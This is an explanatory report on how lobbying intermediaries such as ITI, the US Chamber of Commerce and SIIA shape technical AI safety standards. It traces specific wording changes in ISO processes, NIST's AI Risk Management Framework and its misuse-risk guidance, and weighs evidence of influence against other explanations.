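# How Lobbying Intermediaries Shape Technical AI Safety Standards

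## What AI safety standards are and who lobbies over them

A technical standard is a document, agreed in a recognised body, that sets requirements, test methods or guidance for a product or process. Engineers have written standards for more than a century, for things like screw threads, toys and medical devices, and committees now write them for artificial intelligence (AI). To limit harm, AI safety standards cover how a company should look for dangers in an AI system, which tests it should run, what it should write down and who should be able to step in when the system goes wrong. One example is ISO/IEC 23894, an international guide to managing AI risk.

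A voluntary framework is guidance that no law requires anyone to follow. It serves much the same purpose as a standard but is less formal. The best-known American example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the US Commerce Department.

Lawmakers rely on both kinds of document because a statute usually states little more than a broad aim, such as "manage the risk", and leaves the test, the threshold and the procedure to the standard. In the European Union, a company that follows certain standards is legally presumed to have met the law, and some American states shield companies that follow a named framework. In a standard, "shall" marks what a company must do to comply and "should" marks advice, so an editor who changes "shall" to "should" can remove a duty without any legislature voting on it.

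The companies that will have to comply with AI safety standards want a say in the wording. They often act through a lobbying intermediary, which is a trade association, law firm, consultancy or government affairs firm that lobbies rule-writers on behalf of its members or clients.

### From proposal to vote

Many international AI standards come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committee, JTC 1, covers computing, and its subcommittee SC 42 covers AI. ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country, so a company never votes there in its own name. Instead, it joins the national group that decides its country's vote.

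Work on an ISO standard starts with a proposal, which the national bodies on the relevant committee vote on in a three-month ballot. A simple majority of the participating members must approve it, and at least five must actively support the project and nominate experts. A working group then prepares the working draft. The AI Standards Hub, a British information service, describes a similar first stage at other standards bodies, where proposers show that the work is needed and that the resources exist before subject experts begin to write.

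Participants who already have a text when drafting begins have an advantage. In *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, the civil liberties researcher Kris Shrishak says that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and influence the draft from the start. The closer the finished standard is to that policy, the more easily the company can comply.

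The next version is a committee draft, which the national bodies study and comment on. Comments usually go into a table, where each row lists a clause, the objection to it and proposed replacement wording. The committee works through the rows to reach consensus, which in standards work means general agreement without sustained opposition on a matter of substance and doesn't require unanimity. A determined objector can still delay a text for months, and softening the wording can be the easiest way to end the objection. Once the committee agrees, the text goes out as a draft International Standard. It then needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that cast a vote, according to ISO (2026), and a final confirming vote has the same threshold.

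JTC 1 used to work under its own supplement to the general rulebook. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, told committees that one common edition would replace all the supplements from 5 October 2026, so the AI subcommittee now follows the same procedures as committees on any other subject.

At NIST, staff draft the text, invite comments and decide what to do with them, without a vote. In 2021, for example, NIST published a request for information on its planned AI framework, with numbered questions on matters such as the greatest challenges in managing AI risk, and invited answers by email. A company lobbying at ISO needs allies in enough national bodies to win a ballot, but at NIST a good letter, or a good meeting with the drafters, may be enough. NIST's process is also easier for the public to follow, because it posts comments and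 successive drafts online, while ISO committees mostly keep their working papers among members.

### Who speaks for the companies

A trade association speaks for its members in return for dues. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a large one, with members in hardware, software, digital services and semiconductors. Replying to NIST's request, ITI (2021) called itself the industry's "premier advocate and thought leader". Among other things, it asked NIST to acknowledge in the framework that some AI risks cannot be effectively measured, and to consider that a prescriptive approach might stifle innovation. ITI presented its list of difficulties as the joint work of its staff and members, and did not attribute any item to a particular company. This is a good part of what members pay for, because their position reaches NIST as the view of an industry, they split the cost, and no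 single firm has to publicly defend a statement that could hurt its reputation.

ITI also has a place inside the standards system. The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) runs American participation in JTC 1. According to StandardsPortal, an information site on standards, INCITS's executive board sets American positions there, and many of its subgroups do the same for JTC 1's subcommittees. INCITS's *Contacts/Staff* page states that ITI administers and sponsors the INCITS secretariat, and gives ITI's Washington office as the address. *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025), a directory from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US member of ISO, lists an ITI email address for the JTC 1 administrator.

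ITI lobbies the government over AI rules and also houses the secretariat through which American positions on AI standards pass. It is hard to say how much this matters. The secretariat sends out ballots, keeps records and arranges meetings, but the committee's members vote. The role gives ITI early knowledge and daily contact with the process, but it is not evidence that ITI decides how the United States votes.

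Law firms sell drafting skill, knowledge of procedure and discretion. *A Primer for Navigating the Presidential Appointee Vetting and Confirmation Process* (Kelner, Remus and colleagues, 2024) is about a different subject, but its author biographies describe the services their firm, Covington, offers. Matthew Shapanka advises Fortune 200 companies on AI regulation and other technology policy. His biography lists preparing policy papers for advocacy, coordinating coalitions, and representing clients before Congress, federal agencies and state regulators. He has also drafted dozens of bills and amendments, and once secured a last-minute amendment to a California bill on money transmitters for a financial technology client. A company that wants one phrase changed late in the process could use a lawyer with this experience. If the lawyers assemble a coalition, the letter requesting the change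 can also go out under the coalition's name.

Some of the work that consultancies sell is on standards committees. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on the European committee for AI standards, with no public statement of which clients they represent. Consultancies also have their own interest in the standards they help write, because they can later sell advice on complying with them.

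Government affairs firms sell access to officials and knowledge of timing. Their staff, often former officials, know which office is drafting what, when a decision is due and whom to call. American lobbyists must disclose their clients, the issues, the agencies they contact and their pay. Bloomberg Government, which has analysed these filings since 2016, says that they "capture a slice" of the business. A filing could show that an AI developer paid a firm to talk to the Commerce Department about AI, but it need not include the clause the developer wanted changed.

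Much paid influence does not appear in lobbying filings. Federal lobbying revenue passed $5 billion in the first year of President Trump's second term, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026), but that sum excludes most strategic advice from former lawmakers and most public relations work, polling and paid grassroots campaigns.

### What US lobbying law records

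Suppose a trade association's policy director spends an hour with a NIST computer scientist who is drafting guidance on testing AI models, and asks the scientist to remove a numerical threshold. Would the association have to report the meeting?

The U.S. Senate's text of the *Lobbying Disclosure Act* defines a lobbying contact as an oral, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about any of several matters, including federal legislation, federal rules and "any other program, policy, or position of the United States Government". A NIST framework easily fits that last category, so the subject of the conversation would qualify.

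The policy director may well qualify too. The Act defines a lobbyist as someone whom a client pays to make more than one lobbying contact, and who spends at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. Under thresholds in force since January 2025, an organisation with in-house lobbyists is exempt if it spends no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and an outside firm is exempt if it earns no more than $3,500 a quarter from the client.

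The scientist is where the duty to report falls away. On the executive side the Act covers:

- the President and Vice President
- staff of the Executive Office of the President
- holders of posts at levels I to V of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top appointees
- senior military officers
- people in certain posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character"

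The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the congressional officers who keep the register, says that Congress meant the last item to cover only Schedule C employees, who are political appointees, and that career senior executives are not covered unless they fall under another item. *What is Lobbying Under the LDA*, a guide by the law firm Venable, contrasts this narrow coverage with the nearly blanket coverage of congressional staff. A career scientist at NIST is on none of these lists, so the meeting is not a lobbying contact and the association does not have to report it as one. The same request would have counted if the policy director had made it to the Secretary of Commerce, who holds a level I post.

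A recent change in personnel law complicates this slightly. The White House's Executive Order 14410, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), moved many career posts into a category whose holders are easier to dismiss. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, puts the number at about 8,000 employees, with lawsuits pending. The order probably doesn't make these employees covered officials, because the lobbying law points to a provision on posts that the Office of Personnel Management has excepted from the ordinary civil service, and here the President made the exception. A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the President declared all the listed posts to be of a confidential or policy-making character, in the same words that Congress used in the lobbying law. The scientist is unaffected either way, because the White House appendix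 lists only policy advisors at NIST.

Even a message to a covered official may not count as a lobbying contact, because the Act has nineteen exceptions, and several closely fit standards work. The Act exempts replies to a Federal Register notice that go to the official named in the notice, and written comments in a public proceeding. ITI's 2021 letter to NIST is that kind of document. The Act also exempts communications made while serving on a federal advisory committee and written information that a covered official has requested. Exempting public comments is sensible enough, since anyone can already read them, but the scientist's meeting doesn't count either, and it isn't public.

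The one partial exception is a meeting the association holds to prepare for a later approach to a covered official. The time and money spent on that meeting count as lobbying activity and go into the association's reported totals, but the report would not mention the scientist.

Two further features of the Act make it hard to see who is behind a request. First, when an association or coalition hires lobbyists, the form lists the group as the client rather than its individual members. The registrant has to name a member separately only if that member contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter and actively participates in planning or supervising the lobbying. Paying dues, answering an occasional technical question and attending general meetings do not count as active participation. Second, the Act covers only communications with federal officials, so it does not cover arguments made to other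 experts on an INCITS or ISO committee.

### Rules on balance

American policy relies on a different safeguard inside standards bodies, the make-up of the committee. In Circular A-119, the White House Office of Management and Budget directs agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of standards unique to government, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. To qualify, a standards body needs openness, balance, due process, an appeals procedure and consensus. Balance means that a broad range of parties is meaningfully involved and no single interest dominates the decisions.

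ANSI's *International Procedures* refer to a companion document, the Essential Requirements, for the due-process rules on American National Standards. Under those rules, a standards developer sorts voting members into interest categories, typically producers, users and general interest. The traditional test, which a committee secretary can check, is that no category should hold more than a third of the votes on a safety standard, or a majority on any other kind.

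This yardstick stops manufacturers from passing their own safety rules without other groups' votes, but it does less about hidden financial ties and unequal access. It applies to categories of voter, and a consultant paid by producers may not be listed as a producer. People whom a faulty AI system might harm qualify as an affected interest, but few of them have an employer willing to pay for two years of meetings. The yardstick also doesn't apply to a text that NIST drafts alone, since there is no voting membership to balance.

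### How to tell influence from coincidence

Capture occurs when an industry steers the rules that govern it away from the public interest and towards its own. The economist George Stigler concluded in 1971 that industries generally acquire their regulation and that it is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies this idea to technology law. A few large firms gain a lot from a favourable rule, while the cost is spread so thinly over everyone else that hardly anyone organises against it. Regulators also tend to lack expertise in new technology and have to turn to the industry for guidance. Dickinson concludes that legislators should pass fewer technology-specific laws. That does not follow for anyone who thinks general law leaves serious AI risks uncovered, but the account of how capture happens does not depend on that conclusion.

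Dilution is a change that makes safety content weaker or harder to check, such as removing a threshold or turning a requirement into a recommendation. It describes what happened to a text, whereas capture is a claim about why. Either can occur without the other. A committee may drop a threshold because the measurement behind it proved worthless, which is dilution without capture. Conversely, an industry may capture a standard from the first draft, so that there is never a stronger version to dilute.

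Showing that an intermediary influenced a standard requires a recorded request, a later change to the text in the requested direction, and a check for other explanations. In an invented example, the first draft reads, "The developer shall test the model for dangerous capabilities before release," and the published version reads, "The developer should consider testing the model for dangerous capabilities."

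The second version dilutes the first in three ways. Changing "shall" to "should" turns the requirement into advice. Changing "test" to "consider testing" means a developer can follow that advice by considering a test and deciding against it. Removing "before release" removes the deadline. An auditor could check compliance with the first version by asking for a test report and comparing its date with the release date, but the second version gives the auditor no grounds to ask for a report.

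Suppose that, between the two drafts, an association of AI developers submitted a comment asking for "should" in place of "shall", arguing that no agreed test existed. The later draft made that change, but the comment may not have caused it. A university laboratory with no stake in the matter may have made the same complaint about the tests. The body may have decided to publish the document as guidance, in which case the editor would have changed every "shall" to "should", and the neighbouring clauses will show whether that happened. The duty to test may have moved to another part of the document. A new government may have told the agency to change course.

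It helps to examine each part of the change separately. If every other clause also went from "shall" to "should", the association's letter does not explain that word. But an editorial policy would not explain "consider" or the missing deadline. If the association's letter contained the phrase "should consider testing" and no other comment did, the case for influence on those words is fairly strong. If the letter contained only a request for "flexibility", as forty others did, the case is weak. Statistical research on large numbers of comments can average out some of this coincidence, but a study of a single case cannot.

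The test mostly errs by missing influence that left no written record, such as a request made in a scientist's office or a requirement that the drafters never wrote down because they knew who would object. A case that fails the test may therefore still involve influence.

### The case for having industry in the room

Sometimes the other explanation is that the industry was right. Much of the knowledge needed to write a workable AI standard is held by the companies that build the systems. ITI's letter contains two examples, neither of which weakens the framework. ITI drew NIST's attention to attacks peculiar to AI, such as membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. It also gave NIST good advice in saying that the new framework would need regular updating, because AI had few standards or practices to refer to, whereas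 NIST's earlier Cybersecurity Framework could refer to ones with decades of experience behind them.

A related argument concerns feasibility. If a committee requires companies to test for a property that nobody knows how to measure, companies will comply by filling in a form. ITI suggested policy prototyping, in which the people who will have to apply a framework try out a draft before its release. This would expose such requirements early. It would also let companies claim that a requirement is unworkable when it is merely expensive, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference.

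Companies are also more likely to use a framework they helped to write. This matters when the framework is voluntary, because a strict one that companies ignore may protect fewer people than a milder one they use. The European Commission defended industry's role more broadly when Corporate Europe Observatory asked about the make-up of the European committee. It acknowledged that industry has the majority there and called this "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical".

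These are good reasons for industry to supply evidence and comment on drafts. They are weaker reasons for industry to decide how much risk is acceptable, since knowing how to run a test gives a company no special authority over what counts as passing it. In practice, industry letters tend to combine technical evidence with positions on acceptable risk, and the drafters have to separate the two with less technical knowledge than the people who wrote to them.

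## NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's AI framework follows a pattern from computer security. In 2012 the U.S. Senate debated the Cybersecurity Act, which originally would have let the government set binding security requirements for power grids, pipelines and other critical infrastructure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business association, opposed it. The sponsors then made the standards voluntary and added incentives for companies that adopted them. The Chamber still objected, partly because it expected regulators to make the voluntary standards mandatory. Supporters twice failed to get the 60 votes needed to end debate, and the bill died.

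President Obama instead issued an executive order in February 2013 directing NIST to work with industry on a voluntary framework for reducing cyber risk. NIST published the Cybersecurity Framework a year later, and companies decide how far to apply it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework Request for Information* (2021), a letter to NIST, called the Cybersecurity Framework "successful" and urged NIST to develop its AI framework in the same way.

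The Chamber's worry in 2012 had some basis. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *NIST Releases New Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework for Comment* (2022), told clients that state and federal regulators had already built rules on NIST's voluntary frameworks, citing New York's 2017 cybersecurity regulation for financial companies. Companies have a reason to argue over the wording of voluntary guidance because it can become the basis for binding rules.

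### Four functions

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress ordered NIST to develop a voluntary AI framework. NIST asked its first questions in July 2021 and issued a concept paper that December. It published the initial draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) in March 2022 and the second draft (2022) in August. It released the final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), in January 2023.

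NIST divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a retailer wants to buy an AI system that ranks job applicants.

- **Govern:** executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, assign roles and train staff.
- **Map:** staff write down what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. They should then know enough to decide whether to go ahead.
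- **Measure:** staff choose tests, such as comparing error rates for older and younger applicants, and record which risks they will not measure.
- **Manage:** staff rank the risks and respond to each one. They also keep a way to switch the system off if it does not work as intended.

In *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, which cross-references the framework with another set of controls, Saxton (2026) counts 72 items under the framework's four functions. NIST tends to phrase these items as descriptions of a state of affairs. For example, one in the second draft reads "AI system is evaluated regularly for safety". A retailer using the framework decides what counts as "regularly", which tests to run and what result is good enough.

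### Who wrote to NIST

NIST took written comments throughout and held three workshops. It also mentions "many small group meetings" but doesn't say who attended. NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) has about 90 entries, and its *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* has about 75. Companies, trade associations and consultancies make up much of both lists. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Innocence Project appear only on the second list, so they first commented on a draft after NIST had settled most of the structure.

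Some companies reached NIST by more than one route. Google and Microsoft are members of ITI, the technology trade association, and also commented on both drafts in their own names. The associations also shared language. In 2021 the Chamber asked NIST for guidance on risks that nobody can measure, "without limiting innovation and investments in new and potentially beneficial AI technologies". ITI used the same words in its comments on both drafts.

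ITI and the Chamber had also recommended policy prototyping in 2021, and the Chamber mentioned a successful European trial of it on AI risk assessment. The description matches Open Loop, a programme that Facebook led. If the Chamber meant Open Loop, it presented one company's project to NIST as evidence for a proposal from two associations, without naming the project or the company.

### Wording that ITI asked for

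ITI commented at every stage, and three of its requests are easy to trace through the drafts. One appeared in its comments on the initial draft, where ITI (2022) asked NIST to state that being unable to measure a risk "does not imply that an AI system poses high or infinite risk". NIST left this out of the second draft. ITI repeated the request almost word for word, and NIST wrote in the final version that being unable to measure AI risks properly does not imply that a system "necessarily poses either a high or low risk".

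That sentence most likely came from ITI's letters. ITI's wording was only a warning against too much caution, and NIST added that developers should not treat an unmeasured danger as a small one. NIST left out ITI's further argument that missing data should not be a "justification for halting all use or development of a technology".

ITI also asked for a sentence blaming measurement problems on the "current lack of industry consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". The second draft has nothing like it, but the final version uses ITI's phrase without the word "industry". This is about as good as documentary evidence of influence gets, although another commenter could have submitted the same phrase. The statement was also true, and NIST followed it with a warning that developers can oversimplify or game their measurements. A company could still use the sentence as an excuse for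 not measuring.

ITI also wanted NIST to separate AI systems that affect people, such as those used for face recognition and hiring, from those that do not, such as systems that analyze weather data, factory defects or road conditions. ITI argued that applying the same requirements to both would be onerous and would hinder innovation "with no corresponding benefit". The final version has a new passage on this distinction, under which systems that interact only with other computers and are trained on non-sensitive data may call for lower priority at first.

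The distinction is reasonable for privacy, which was ITI's main example, but works less well for physical safety. A system that misjudges the state of a road can get someone killed without handling personal data. NIST seems to have recognised the problem, because it added that such systems "can have downstream safety or social implications" and that organisations should keep assessing them.

All three changes appeared only in the final version. NIST had stopped taking comments on the second draft in September 2022 and did not publish a third, so anyone who disliked the new wording had no further comment round to object in.

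### A consultancy's notes in the margin

Avanade, a consultancy that Accenture and Microsoft founded, returned both drafts with notes in the margins. The second draft described security concerns about training and output data. Avanade pointed out that the system itself also needs protection, and NIST added it. Avanade also complained twice that the drafts neglected the environmental impact of AI, and the final version mentions the energy and environmental implications of heavy computing. Both edits made the text more complete, and neither obviously favours a client.

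Avanade's comment on psychological harm had a less lasting effect. The company said that the safety passage in the initial draft seemed to cover only physical safety. In the second draft, NIST wrote that AI systems should not "cause physical or psychological harm" or endanger life, health, property or the environment. NIST removed the words about physical or psychological harm from the final version and kept the rest.

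NIST probably removed psychological harm from the sentence to correct a quotation, although the change looks like dilution. NIST had presented the sentence as a quotation from an ISO/IEC specification, and the shorter version matches the specification's wording. NIST could still have mentioned psychological harm in a separate sentence. Readers of the final safety passage would not know that an earlier version included it.

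### Audits and affected communities

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was concerned about outside auditors. Its *C TEC RFI RMF Initial Draft* (2022) asked NIST to state that companies may audit their own systems and that auditing "does not necessarily mean 'external audit'".

In the initial draft, NIST wrote that "an independent third party" or experts who had not worked on a system as front-line developers should ideally judge whether its benefits outweigh its risks. In the second draft, NIST moved independent assessment to the measure function, dropped the word "ideally", and listed internal experts before independent assessors, joining the two with "and/or". NIST also removed "auditing" from a list of activities that company policies should cover.

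The timing fits the Chamber's request, but the rest of the evidence is mixed. The initial draft already allowed internal experts. NIST dropped "auditing" along with "development" and "testing" when it replaced the whole list with the names of the framework's functions. It never included the disclaimer the Chamber wanted. In the second draft, it added that independent review improves testing and can reduce conflicts of interest, which did not serve the Chamber's aims. The final version changed "ongoing audits or monitoring" to "ongoing testing or monitoring", but the draft immediately after the Chamber's letter had kept the original phrase.

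A change to the govern function probably did more harm. The initial draft called for processes to ensure that considerations from "potentially impacted individuals and communities are fully taken into account". The Chamber asked for trade associations to be included in these processes. The second draft changed the heading to "Processes are in place for robust stakeholder engagement". Because trade associations are stakeholders, the new heading gave the Chamber what it wanted, but it no longer separately mentioned the people a system might harm.

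Avanade had criticised the same item for another reason, noting that the two detailed items below the old heading did not support its reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST may have been fixing that mismatch. Its rewrite answered both comments, so the drafts alone can't show which one prompted it.

### What NIST turned down

ITI's most persistent unsuccessful request was for more safety content. It wanted NIST to add a fifth function, "Respond", covering what an organisation does when an AI system fails, such as retraining the model or adjusting its metrics. ITI argued that including this work in the manage function played down the importance of a separate incident plan. It made the request in its comments on the concept paper and both drafts, but NIST kept four functions each time.

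NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses for AI. NIST's plans include updating its incident response guidance and looking at new resources to help model developers prepare.

NIST's 2021 questions included avoiding a risk among the possible responses to it. The Chamber objected that "avoiding risk is an infeasible metric for any technology, system, or program", and asked NIST to focus on mitigation. The Chamber misread a standard term in risk management, where avoiding a risk means deciding against the activity that creates it, which any company can do. NIST kept the word in both drafts but accepted the broader point, adding a passage to the second draft about how trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive.

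The second draft also describes the framework as "pro-innovation", a word missing from the same list in the initial draft. Both ITI and the Chamber had pressed NIST about innovation, but so many commenters had reason to make that general appeal that the new word is poor evidence of any one group's influence.

### The test publishers keep score

The Association of Test Publishers (ATP) represents companies that produce exams and other assessments, including tests for job applicants. The ATP published *ATP at Odds with the National Institute of Standards and Technology*, in which its general counsel, Alan Thiemann, compares what the association requested with what it got.

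| ATP's request | Thiemann's finding |
|---|---|
| A narrower definition of AI | Partly met |
| A clear distinction between "principles" and "attributes" | Not met |
| A structure built on specific controls, to match NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks | Not met |
| Low, moderate and high tiers of risk | Not met |
| A profile for the assessment industry | No response from NIST |

Even ATP's partial success is doubtful. Thiemann considers NIST's phrase "generate outputs" equivalent to ATP's "reach outcomes". But NIST says it adapted its definition from a 2019 recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and from an ISO/IEC standard, and it could have taken the idea from either of these rather than from ATP. Thiemann was also unhappy that the definition does not exclude ordinary software that automates manual tasks.

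The Cybersecurity Framework also consists of functions, categories and subcategories, so the complaint about structure is only partly right. Unlike the AI framework, the Cybersecurity Framework links its subcategories to specific controls in other standards, so a company can look up what to do. ITI asked NIST to build a similar online set of references for AI.

ATP wanted controls and risk tiers that the framework left out, which suggests that not all of industry wanted a loose document. A small association without a large compliance staff may well prefer more definite instructions. But ATP wasn't asking for strict ones. It kept working with the Chamber on an American framework because it feared that, without a suitable one, states would impose "overly burdensome AI requirements" on testing organisations.

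### Why there are no thresholds

NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. Where no law or sector guideline applies, organisations should define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. Each organisation also chooses its own metrics and the thresholds for unacceptable results. Two hospitals could use the same diagnostic system, set different limits on missed cancers and both follow the framework.

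The initial draft had a section called "Risk Thresholds", which defined thresholds as values that trigger a response and noted that some risks raise the question of whether anyone should build the system at all. NIST still left others to set the values, and the Chamber "strongly" agreed with letting organisations define their own. In the second draft, NIST renamed the section "Risk Tolerance" and dropped the explanation of thresholds. Tolerance is harder to audit than a threshold because someone must turn it into a number before an auditor can compare a test result with it.

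At the same time, NIST added a stronger instruction that development and deployment should stop "in a safe manner" if a system is already doing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk. In the second draft, the pause lasts until the developer has sufficiently "mitigated" the risks. The final version says "managed", which is a little looser because the second draft lists accepting a risk and transferring it to someone else among the ways of managing it. The instruction is still the most demanding safety content in the framework, but it depends on the developer to recognise that its own system meets either condition.

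Lobbying in 2021 and 2022 does not explain the missing thresholds well. NIST's first request for information already listed "non-prescriptive" among the framework's planned qualities, so the Chamber's letter supported a decision that NIST had made. ITI pushed somewhat the other way. Although it did not want NIST to label particular uses as high-risk, it repeatedly asked for criteria to help organisations judge how risky a use is and set thresholds, and complained that these were "still missing" from the second draft.

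The AI framework's wide scope explains its lack of numerical limits better than NIST's mandate does. NIST wrote the framework for every sector and use, and no single error rate suits both a film recommender and a cancer scan. Measurement was also immature, as ITI repeatedly pointed out, which made precise limits hard to justify. NIST's mandate explains why the framework is voluntary, but voluntary documents can contain numbers. NIST's digital identity guidelines, for example, set a minimum password length that private companies are free to ignore.

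NIST could have recommended that companies publish the risk tolerance they choose, despite the framework's wide scope and the state of measurement. This would have required no new science and would have let outsiders compare developers. Lobbying is a more plausible influence here. The Chamber asked NIST to consider privacy, security and intellectual property when companies share details of their algorithms. The transparency passage in the second draft has no such qualification, but the final version advises weighing transparency against the resources it requires and "the need to safeguard proprietary information". Many companies could have asked for the same thing, so the link to the Chamber is only moderate.

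The documents indicate that the associations influenced particular sentences, but the decision to leave thresholds to users came before their letters. The Chamber may have had a larger effect in 2012, when it helped defeat binding rules and NIST's voluntary model took their place.

### The generative AI profile

A profile applies the framework to a particular use or technology. In October 2023 President Biden ordered NIST to write one for generative AI, which creates text, images and other content. NIST published a draft in April 2024, took comments from companies, trade associations and others until early June, and issued the final version in July. It covers twelve risks, including confabulation, in which a model confidently presents false information, and help with chemical or biological weapons.

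The draft had more than 400 suggested actions, and the final version has just over 200. Companies facing the longer list had an obvious interest in the cut, but the totals don't show how much of it came from removing safety content and how much from merging overlapping items. A shorter list may also lead to more testing in practice, because a list of 400 actions is hard for a small company to use.

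### The order to revise and the campaign to keep

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a revision of the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion and climate change", as quoted in Axios's *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework*. The clearest target is a category of the govern function that prioritizes workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. NIST included it to help manage risk, because teams with varied backgrounds are more likely to notice problems. The framework also has an item on the environmental impact of training models. Misinformation appears mainly in the generative AI profile, under "information integrity".

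Removing these references would leave the four functions and the stop instruction in place. It could still remove some safety content, because developers trying to identify whom their systems might harm would be prompted less to ask anyone beyond the people they usually consult.

Ten trade groups wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in February 2026 to defend the framework. They called it the "ideal vehicle to help execute the Administration's priorities", including faster innovation and fewer regulatory barriers. The signatories included the American Bankers Association, TechNet, the Business Software Alliance, the Consumer Technology Association and the carmakers' Alliance for Automotive Innovation. The last three had commented on both drafts of the framework in 2022.

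Lobbyists defended the framework even though the government that publishes it wants less regulation. One reason is that their members had spent time and money building internal procedures around it, and lobbyists told Axios they feared a broad rewrite could upend that work. The groups also argued that their members need the framework's common language and standards to adopt AI widely. For instance, a bank that buys an AI system can ask the supplier about its risk management in terms that both already know.

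The lobbyists also worried that a rewrite could prompt states to issue their own blueprints, much as ATP had feared in 2023. Some state laws reward companies that follow the framework, which gives it a legal value that a rewrite could disturb. The framework also suits companies because each one sets its own risk tolerance. The trade groups were defending a stable, familiar and flexible text, so their letter is weak evidence that the framework makes AI systems safer. It does suggest that companies use the framework, because few would pay to protect a document they ignored.

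Lobbyists expected a revised version soon after the letter, but NIST does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. It has updated other material, and by 30 September 2026 it had retitled its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017). In November NIST (2026) released a draft report on attacks against AI systems in a new "SI" series, with comments open until 18 December. The announcement does not mention a new framework. Saxton checked the cross-reference on 10 November and still used version 1.0, though a private website is weaker evidence than a notice from NIST.

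The trade groups wanted the delay, but their letter may not have caused it. NIST may not have finished the revision. Before the Action Plan, it had committed to a formal review by 2028.

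## NIST's guidance on misuse and on AI agents

NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework for any AI system. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to produce guidelines for testing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could, for example, make it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. Days later the department announced the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a new office inside NIST that took on the most dangerous systems.

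The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center is so small that it needs outside expertise. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

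### The consortium

The institute recruited outsiders through a consortium that started in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including AI developers, universities, civil society groups and trade associations. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract that lets a federal laboratory share staff and facilities with a partner but not pay it. NIST set up five working groups on generative AI risk, synthetic content, capability evaluations, safety and security, and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses).

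One consortium member is the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade association of nearly 400 companies. In a June 2024 public comment on NIST's draft generative AI profile, SIIA (2024) said that, as a consortium member, it was "pleased to participate in the development" of the profile. It could therefore reach the drafters through both the consortium and the public comment process. Unlike public comments, working group conversations usually leave no record that anyone can read, and the law on research agreements protects confidential business information that members supply.

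### Two drafts on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also known as NIST AI 800-1, came out as a draft in July 2024. It sets seven nonbinding objectives for developers. Before training a model, a developer should forecast what the model will be able to do and list who might misuse it and how. The developer should then protect the model from theft, test it, add safeguards, watch for misuse after release and publish an account of these steps.

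The institute published a second draft in January 2025, after hearing from more than 70 experts. NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists the main additions, such as new appendices and more attention to open models, but not the following changes.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Define a risk threshold for each type of misuse | Consider risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances" |
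| Red teams | Rely on outside experts who are "meaningfully independent" of the developer | Consider independence as one factor in choosing the team |
| Wider access to a model | Allow it "only when misuse risks are adequately managed" | Base the decision on the available safeguards and how well they work |
| Too much risk before release | Modify, delay or cancel the release | Decide whether to modify or delay it |
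| No adequate safeguard | Change the development plan, "or else not develop the model at all" | Change the plan, if necessary by delaying development |
| Recipients of information on risk management | Independent people with the power to disclose failings publicly | Other developers and firms in the supply chain, "as appropriate" |

All six changes are dilution, but the evidence that lobbying caused them varies a good deal.

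The evidence is strongest for the clause on wider access. In September 2024, SIIA singled out that objective as "extremely difficult for any developer to realize", and harder still for developers of open models (SIIA, 2024). It argued that people would expect developers to eliminate any possibility of harm, even though the institute let each developer set its own risk tolerance. The institute then removed the words "only when". However, SIIA did not propose the replacement wording, and other groups complained about the same objective. The institute also did not drop the old rule entirely, since developers should still record why they judged a release to be within their risk tolerances.

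In their letters, neither SIIA nor the Chamber of Commerce asked the institute to delete thresholds. SIIA said only that immature measurement makes it hard for an organisation to settle on a tolerance. NIST had replaced thresholds with tolerance in its general framework in 2022, so the institute may simply have been following NIST's existing terminology.

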